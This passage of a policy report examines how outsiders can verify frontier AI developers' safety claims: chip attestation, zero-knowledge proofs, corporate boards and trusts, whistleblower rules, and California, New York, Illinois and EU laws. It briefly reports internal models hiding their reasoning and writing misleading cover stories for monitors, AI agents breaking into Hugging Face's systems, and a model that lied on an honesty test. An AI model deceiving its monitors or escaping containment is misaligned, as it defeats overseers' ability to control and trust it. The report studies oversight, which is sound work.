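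Shavit's snapshots and the shared data centres where rival governments could rerun each other's work are still proposals. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the approaches they covered needed years of research. Some pilots have since started. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its own pilot, which combines network recording with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Both are far smaller than a frontier developer's data centres.

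### What outsiders still have to trust

An attestation depends on the hardware maker's signature. Anyone who misused or stole the maker's signing keys could make altered software look approved. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers, so that readers can rely on whichever maker they trust. This makes the result harder to fake, but a flaw in any one of the systems could expose the model's weights and the audit questions.

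Researchers with physical access to the machines have also broken such protections. Developers often control the buildings that house their chips, and the Gemini pilot ran in Google's own cloud. An attestation from a machine in a neutral data centre would be better evidence. For machines that stay with the developer, Shavit recommends tamper-evident packaging and random inspections, because most physical attacks leave damage that is hard to hide.

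These weaknesses matter more between rival states than between a company and its regulator. MIRI's *Summary* points out that domestic companies are usually less willing to break the law, so some of the strictest methods would be excessive for them. However, AAL-4 auditors would need those methods.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to trust a chip maker, but they take much more computing and usually cover less of the system:

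| | Hardware attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking answers | 2.2 times the cost of the same type of processor without an enclave, in the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues | 72 to 94 times the chip time of the answer, with FlashProve |
| What outsiders trust | The chip maker, and that nobody has tampered with the chip | The mathematics and the program that checks the proof |
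| What it covers | All the software the chip measured, which can include safety classifiers | The computation in the proof, usually that of one model |
| Undeclared chips | Not covered | Not covered |

A developer could combine the two methods by attesting to every answer and proving a random one in 1,000. The attestations would cover the filters, and customers would learn from a failed proof that someone had faked attestations for the model.

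Neither method helps with chips that inspectors don't know about. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to locate some of them. Several companies could also each contribute a small share of their chips to one hidden run. Once a model exists, someone can copy its weights and run them on consumer hardware that no inspector monitors. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend whistleblower programmes and staff interviews alongside the technical checks. An engineer who has worked in an undeclared data centre can report it even if its chips have never produced an attestation.

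## Can boards, trusts and employees hold a company to its claims?

Directors, trustees and engineers already see much of the evidence that outside auditors have to negotiate for. An internal check gives some of these people the power to stop a decision, or protects them if they report one. Its weakness is that the company usually pays these people and often chose them.

Protecting employees who report breaches makes breaches easier to detect. A board that can dismiss the chief executive can punish one who orders a breach, but only if the board finds out about it.

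### OpenAI's board in 2023

A non-profit controlled OpenAI in 2023, and its directors' duty was to the mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. They chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval. On November 17 they fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned four days later after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

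OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, but it couldn't make employees stay and work for his successor. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Many were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the deal might well have collapsed without Altman. The directors also gave the staff almost no evidence for their accusation against him.

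How far Altman's dismissal was about safety is still disputed. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal, and OpenAI said in its March 2024 summary of the review that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, said in May 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, responded by citing the review. If Toner is right, even a board with full legal authority couldn't rely on what Altman told it about the company's safety procedures.

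### What the non-profit can still stop

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

The clearest veto at OpenAI belongs to its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI agreed to this in its dealings with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged its restructuring. It also agreed that its directors must consider only the mission, not investors' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. These terms are harder to drop than a clause in its Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI would have to answer to officials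 who can go to court.

The foundation's independence is limited. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of its directors also sat on the board they were supposed to supervise. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. In November 2025, Kolter cited confidentiality in declining to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one. It is therefore unclear whether the veto deters risky launches or has never had any effect.

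### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and may not have a financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board picked the first five in 2023. Anthropic says the existing trustees have since selected new ones in consultation with the company.

The trust's main power is to elect and remove a majority of the directors, which it can do through a special share. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who all advised Anthropic on the trust's design, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees also get advance notice of certain major decisions and can request information. The company can refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

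The trust has used its power to appoint directors. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had put Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on the board, which gave trust-appointed directors a majority. By then the company had dropped its commitment to pause. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October. That left its appointees with three of the six occupied seats, and Anthropic's chief executive could break a tie.

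A change Anthropic made on April 29, 2026 also gave the trust a direct role in verification. Anthropic now needs the trust's approval for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, and the trust can ask for a review itself. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also disqualifies a reviewing organisation that has a financial interest in Anthropic. Nobody who works on the review, or manages those who do, may be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at the company. This rule partly addresses Gyges's complaint about METR's social ties, though it doesn't cover friendships and applies only to formal reviews under the policy.

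But the trustees can't ordinarily veto a release, and Anthropic only has to consult them before it changes the policy. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's share prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a model too dangerous to launch, their strongest move would be to replace directors, who could then overrule or replace the chief executive, but that would be slow if the release were only a week away.

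### Who can overrule the trust?

Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this "a kind of failsafe" and say the required majority grows over time. Anthropic argued that an experimental structure needed such a provision in case it worked badly. The trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check how large the majority has to be.

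Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 changed who holds the votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Other employees get a separate class of shares with votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

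New investors can't outvote the founders, so the listing hasn't exposed Anthropic's leaders to a shareholder revolt against safety spending. The greater risk is that the people the trust is meant to restrain will agree with each other. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

The founders' control isn't permanent. Their special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the holding company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic eventually, but thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". In October its four members were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of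 the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Paul Christiano, one of the original five, had founded an AI alignment research centre.

A trustee who owns no shares can still have a conflict of interest, because one who might want a senior job at the company has a reason to avoid a fight with its leaders. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026 and later stepped down to become Anthropic's Chief Global Affairs Officer, according to Anthropic's announcement. Nothing suggests that the prospect of the job affected his conduct as a trustee, but a waiting period between the two roles would help reduce this kind of conflict.

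| | OpenAI's board in 2023 | OpenAI Foundation since October 2025 | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its members | The board itself | The foundation's board itself | The trustees, after consulting Anthropic |
| Who can remove them or override them | Other directors | Other directors | Trustees face yearly reappointment by their peers; founders and employees together can overrule the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading |
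| What it can block | Any decision, by dismissing the chief executive | The release of a model | The choice of outside reviewers, and a Risk Report that rests largely on competitors' risks |
| Known use of its power | Dismissed Altman, who returned in four days | No public case of a blocked release | Appointed directors; no public case of removing one or rejecting a reviewer |

Other developers have weaker checks than this. Google DeepMind spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so he can replace directors who overrule him.

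### What employees are allowed to say

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed couldn't mention the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign and said the shares had made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

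Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and that the company had never taken any back. OpenAI released former employees from the agreements. Because of the agreements, silence from people who had left OpenAI before then was poor evidence that they had nothing to report. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that this conflicted with the company's mission, and said that anyone who had signed one was free to raise safety concerns.

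Anthropic's policy now rules out non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public, and lets people disclose that a non-disparagement clause exists. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The possible recipients include an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and must include a board member if the complaint is about that officer. The company promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. If it confirms a breach that involves a serious safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but telling the public is optional. OpenAI has published its policy on raising concerns, and the Future of Life Institute noted in 2025 that no other company it graded had done so in full.

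### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives certain employees legal protections that a company cannot withdraw, unlike its own reporting policy. Frontier developers may not punish these employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They also may not use contracts to prevent such reports. A risk is broadly "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

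The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel and give the person who reports monthly updates. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

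The protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who finds a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It doesn't cover talking to a journalist. Much of what worries AI researchers isn't illegal, or isn't specific enough to count as a "specific and substantial danger", so the statute may not protect an employee who reports that the company is training models too fast to control them.

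The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It goes further in one respect, because it can protect someone who goes public, for instance after authorities fail to act on a report.

### What staff have told the public

Employees have nevertheless voiced concerns. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, a source told Axios there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). In September, Fortune (2026) reported warnings around an Anthropic researcher's resignation, including one that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

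The broadest account, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026), appeared on November 24. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some staff thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

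No outside test of a public product could have revealed this. Parts of it also fit UK AISI's findings about models' written reasoning. But the sources are anonymous, and readers can't see the test results or tell how many people "many" employees refers to at companies with thousands of staff.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it, noting that it had recently delayed training to improve security. Six days later, Anthropic announced its limited pause. It may already have been planning the pause, so the timing doesn't show that the staff accounts had any effect.

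### How far to trust an insider

A breach is more likely to be reported when more employees know about it. Suppose each employee who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 20 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If 200 know, it is about 87%. Anthropic's promise to show its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees therefore makes it more likely that someone would report a breach, although the real chance is probably lower than this calculation suggests because colleagues influence each other's decisions.

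The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If each of 200 people has a 1% chance of mistaking something harmless for a scandal, someone will probably raise a false alarm. An engineer may see a frightening test result without knowing that another team has already dealt with it. One anonymous warning is therefore a good reason to investigate, but not enough to conclude that a company has lied.

Shares give employees a reason to stay quiet, especially now that Anthropic's shares have a market price. They may also make a worried researcher's doubts more credible, because publicly calling the company dangerous could reduce the value of the researcher's own shares. Employees who have already sold enough to live on are freer to speak frankly. But the people who contact journalists aren't a random sample of the staff, because worried employees have more reason to do so than satisfied ones, and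 the most senior have more to lose.

Secrecy rules protect the public as well as the company. An employee who published what a model knows about weapons, or how the company guards its weights, could cause the harm they were warning about. But a company can also use these rules against a critic. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said the document in question was harmless, and that a memo he had sent the board about weak security was part of the reason he was fired. OpenAI denied firing him for raising security concerns. Tighter security also means that fewer people see the most sensitive work, so fewer could report a problem with it.

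Embedded evaluators have clearance to see the evidence behind an employee's complaint, so the employee wouldn't have to leak it. They could also survey the whole research staff anonymously and publish the share who think the company's risk assessment is wrong, which would be more informative than the number of employees who spoke to reporters.

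## What does the law require, and what follows a false claim?

A company that ignores its own safety framework may lose some trust if an employee or an evaluator reveals it. Since January 2026, ignoring the framework has also been illegal for large developers in California. New York and Illinois have passed similar acts, and the European Union has regulated general-purpose models since August 2025.

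### How a promise becomes a duty

Suppose a company writes in its framework that classifiers will screen every conversation for requests about biological weapons, then leaves them off in one product. A law can apply to this in five ways.

A duty to publish requires the company to have a written framework. A duty to follow that framework makes the missing classifiers a violation. If the company tells people that the classifiers are running everywhere, a ban on false statements makes that a second violation. A duty to report incidents gives the authorities some evidence without anyone having to ask for it, and a duty to undergo audits means that auditors inspect the company. In the inequality for binding promises, the duty to follow the framework and the ban on false statements attach a penalty (L) to a breach, while reports and audits raise the chance of detection (p).

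California's SB 53 contains all of these except the audit. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected the law to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States.

The ban on false statements also applies outside the framework, so an interview or a blog post could break it. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the AGORA database of AI laws, a developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks its frontier models pose, or about how it manages them. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic, for example, said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "not yet by a factor of 2". METR thought this understated the pace, but it matched Anthropic's central estimate, so a prosecutor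 would probably struggle to prove that it was unreasonable.

A promise is harder to punish as a false statement, because it is false only if the company makes it intending to break it. OpenAI could therefore fall short of Altman's pledge of "employee level" access without violating SB 53, unless it had written the pledge into its framework.

Companies also choose which promises go into the document that the law enforces. Gallagher's essay *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's tracking, describes how Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. The framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic kept its more detailed commitments in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Gallagher considers legally unenforceable. Gallagher seems mostly right,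 although the ban on false statements could still apply if Anthropic claimed to have followed the policy when it hadn't.

### Four sets of rules

The three American acts share much of their wording. The figures below come from the acts themselves, including New York's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
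|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models; the strictest duties generally start at 10²⁵ operations |
| What developers must disclose | A framework, a report with each new model, and confidential summaries of risks from internal use | The same, with the framework described "in detail", plus ownership details | The same as California, plus a redacted audit report and ownership details | A public summary of training data, and documentation for the regulator; under the code, also a safety framework and model reports for the regulator |
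| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who checks | State officials; no audit required | State officials, with a dedicated office; no audit required | An independent auditor every year, and state officials | The European Commission's AI Office; under the code, often outside evaluators too |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
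| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

The code of practice is voluntary. A company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, and other companies must show this some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The EU gives its regulator more power than the American states give theirs. The AI Office can test a model itself, and the Commission can order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. But companies send much of their safety evidence to the EU regulator and need to publish only summaries, and only where necessary, so the public may learn less from the EU's rules than from California's.

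The American definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. If a foreign state stole the weights of a company's strongest model, the company would have to report the theft as unauthorised access only if it led to death or injury. A loss of control counts on the same condition. Death or injury is not required if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody died when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, so a duty to report would probably have depended on the deception clause. The European code treats the theft of a model's weights as a reportable incident in itself.

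California's legislature narrowed the definition shortly before it passed the act. Other late changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception and made risk assessments of internal models confidential, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025). The analysis lists Anthropic as a supporter of the bill and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. In New York, where the maximum fine had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, an amendment divided both figures by ten, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

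All three acts let a company weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days of any material change. This rule would have made xAI and Google DeepMind explain the revisions they left largely unexplained in 2025, but it wouldn't have prevented those revisions.

### What Illinois auditors must examine

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the requirement a first, with no equivalent in California or New York. From 2028, each large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's section on frameworks and disclosure.

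That section includes the duty to follow the framework, so the auditor has to compare what the company promised with what it did. It also includes the ban on false statements, so the act, read literally, requires the auditor to check whether the company has misled anyone about catastrophic risk, which is close to verifying its safety claims. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, which the audit doesn't cover.

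The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied and describe any material deviations and the reasons for them. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority to carry out the framework, and explain the auditor's methods and the information reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it.

The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good, so a company that promised little and kept its word would pass. Gallagher expects this to happen with Anthropic's compliance framework, which she thinks the company designed to be easy to satisfy.

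Auditors have a right to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require them to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The act doesn't expressly give auditors a right to test models, so auditors and companies may disagree about whether queries to an internal model are "reasonably necessary". Even without testing models, an auditor could have discovered that Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats without its biological-weapons classifiers, by comparing deployment records with the framework in which the company promised to use those classifiers everywhere.

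The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the redactions and justify them as far as it safely can. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The company must keep a full copy for as long as the model is in use and five years afterwards, but the act gives state officials no clear right to see it on request. Unless they went to court, they could therefore have a conclusion without the evidence for it, like readers of METR's November assessment.

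### Independent, but of whom?

The Illinois act defines independence mainly in terms of money. A developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must disclose any conflicts of interest among the staff who did the work and explain how it manages them.

These rules would exclude an auditor that owned shares in the developer. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so a court might or might not count Accenture's partnership with Anthropic, or the free tokens that METR accepts. Friendships don't disqualify anyone, and nothing prevents an auditor from taking a job at the company the month after the audit. The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as did the Gujarat factories whose auditors reported many false readings.

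Bramwell's (2026) column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, which also ran in the Chicago Tribune, raises a more basic objection, that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those standards cover company accounts, not frontier AI. It also calls for auditors with experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and most of those experts work for the developers.

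California's legislators had the same worry, so an earlier draft of SB 53 delayed its audit duty until 2030 to give what the California State Assembly called a "nascent industry" time to grow. The final act dropped the duty altogether. Illinois allowed less than 18 months between the governor's signature in July 2026 and the start of its audit duty.

The objection is serious but can probably be met. Few companies have both a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million, so Illinois needs perhaps a dozen competent audits a year. METR, SecureBio and AVERI already do related work, and a large accounting firm could hire specialists. A legal deadline also gives people a reason to enter the business, since companies will have to buy audits. The greater danger is that the first auditors will only check paperwork because no standard requires more.

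Other states have started developing the missing standards. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes two California measures from 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency convenes working groups on standards for AI auditors, and AB 1405 sets up a public registry and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. If these efforts succeed, auditors in Illinois could adopt California's standards before their first reports are due.

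### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model the company had rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's wishes), and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

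Gallagher points to OpenAI's own safety report. In the introduction, OpenAI announced that it was activating the safeguards associated with the rating, but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that could also act autonomously over long periods. It said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both read the text and concluded it wasn't ambiguous.

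OpenAI's reading has some merit. A model that can find security flaws but can't pursue a plan for long is less likely to escape its developer's control, and companies often find that their rules cover cases they didn't have in mind. But OpenAI could have corrected the framework before the release. Its reading also makes the safeguards depend on an ability that OpenAI can't reliably test for, so the company might never have to apply them.

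SB 53 gives the state a way to settle such a dispute. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework can be fined, and the good-faith exception doesn't apply because it covers only false statements. A court would have to decide what the framework meant. Only California's attorney general can bring the case, so the Midas Project can't sue. Gallagher reports no official action against OpenAI and notes that no independent body exists to resolve such disagreements before a model is released.

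The case also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, since a precise framework is easier to break. In its August 2025 framework, xAI set an unusually precise rule that it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 hadn't taken effect yet, but under it a prosecutor would have a much easier case against xAI than against OpenAI, because xAI had committed to a specific number.

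Google's dispute with the Midas Project depended on which model the public was using. In February 2026, Google shipped an update to Gemini's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations for any material increase in performance. It first said that its existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, then said that it had done additional ones. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to Gallagher that the update had run on a new model all along. SB 53 requires a published report for a "substantially modified" model, but each company describes in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial.

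### How large are the fines?

A fine of $1 million is small for these companies. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. In the earlier example, a company gained $200 million by skipping its promised tests, so a single $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain.

The fines apply per violation, however, and the acts don't specify how to count violations. If a company ran a model for 100 days without a promised safeguard, a court might find one violation or a hundred. The table shows how likely a penalty must be to outweigh a gain of $200 million.

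| Law | Total penalty | Chance of a penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| California, 100 violations | $100 million | No chance is high enough |
| New York or Illinois, 100 violations | $298 million | More than 67% |
| New York's original fines, 100 violations | $2.98 billion | More than 7% |
| EU, turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | More than 33% |

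The New York and Illinois figures assume a $1 million fine for the first day and $3 million for each of the next 99 days. Under this assumption, cutting New York's fines to a tenth of their original size made a large difference. The European maximum rises with a company's turnover, so it remains significant as the company grows. The actual fine can be lower, and the Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

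A company could lose more than the fine. A lawsuit by the state could force it to hand over internal documents, and a finding that it lied about safety might drive away customers. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who can sue over misleading statements that affected the share price. These losses could easily exceed $1 million, but they are uncertain, and a company that expects a quick settlement may ignore them.

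The penalties for failing to register are even weaker. From January 2027, a large developer can't legally operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a statement of its ownership and contacts. A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any fees it owes.

### Lawsuits over claims that ChatGPT was safe

Older laws against deceiving consumers can be more expensive to break. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading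 age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. No court has decided whether OpenAI's safety claims were false.

These suits concern harm to individual users, which usually falls far short of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. They are easier to bring in some ways, because injured users and their conversations can provide evidence. If a developer claims that its model won't help anyone build a weapon, there are no victims to provide evidence until that claim proves badly wrong.

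Courts can count many violations of consumer law in a single case. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. At $1,250 per violation, that implies around 240,000 violations. A company that misleads many customers about a product's safety can therefore owe hundreds of times the $1 million that SB 53 allows for one false statement about a catastrophe.

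But "safe" is a vague word, and OpenAI may argue that no reasonable customer would take it as a guarantee. A company that fears such lawsuits might improve its product, or it might stop calling the product safe. Customers would then have less information, though they would no longer rely on a claim that nobody had checked.

### Do disclosure laws lack force?

Gallagher argues that the state laws set few minimum standards for a framework, provide no independent check that a company followed it, and do nothing to stop the company from weakening it. Illinois will partly address the lack of independent checks in 2028. To set minimum standards, Gallagher wants a body like the one that writes American accounting standards, where independent experts set the rules under a federal regulator. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, for governments to set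 the outcomes and license competing private regulators to achieve them.

Others argue that nobody yet knows what the standards should be. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, also regards SB 53's lack of prescriptions as a strength. The history of company frameworks gives this argument some support. If a legislature had copied Anthropic's 2023 policy into law, developers might now be spending money on requirements that Anthropic itself considers mistaken.

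*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer (Ziosi 2026), calls SB 53 a "critical first step". The act is meant to produce evidence that later laws can use, and so help legislators avoid locking in bad rules too early or acting too late. The report says California has to strengthen, among other things, its supply of competent evaluators and the information it receives about serious incidents. It also recommends that the state prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

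Cuéllar, a co-author of the report, now works at Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on it, is now at OpenAI. Another co-author has joined the California office that receives companies' incident reports. The report discloses these moves, and it calls for stronger checks, which a company wouldn't obviously want. Still, the people who know enough to assess such a law often end up working for the companies it covers or the agency that runs it.

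The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A disclosure law can be a sensible start and still have fines too small to change a large company's decisions. Legislators could raise the fine for lying, or require a company to give notice before it weakens its framework, without having to predict which safeguards will matter in 2030. Both changes could leave the technical content to the developers, as Bailey and Ball want.

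From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish an anonymised yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, and another department must recommend whether to update the act's definitions. That department must consider whether outsiders could verify that the act covers a company, since checking the threshold of 10²⁶ operations requires training records that only the developer holds.

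CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus around laws that require companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center thinks California, New York and Illinois may in effect set a national standard, because developers are likely to follow the strictest common rules wherever they operate.

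### Federal power without published criteria

The federal government has stopped a release without any such statute. In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

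This was a much stronger constraint than a $1 million fine. If the two models accounted for just 1% of sales at a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, nineteen days without them would cost it about $10 million. A company that knows the government can do this has good reason to cooperate with a nominally voluntary framework.

But nobody outside the process can tell what a developer has to do to avoid such an order. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Officials may have good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but those reasons don't apply to the standard itself. Unless officials publish it, a careful company can't prepare, and the public can't tell a decision about safety from one about politics or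 trade. And if the government let a dangerous model through, outsiders would have no rule to hold it to.

Federal action could also remove the state duties. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Illinois's law lets a developer comply with a federal law instead, but only if the federal law also requires independent audits that are at least roughly as strict.
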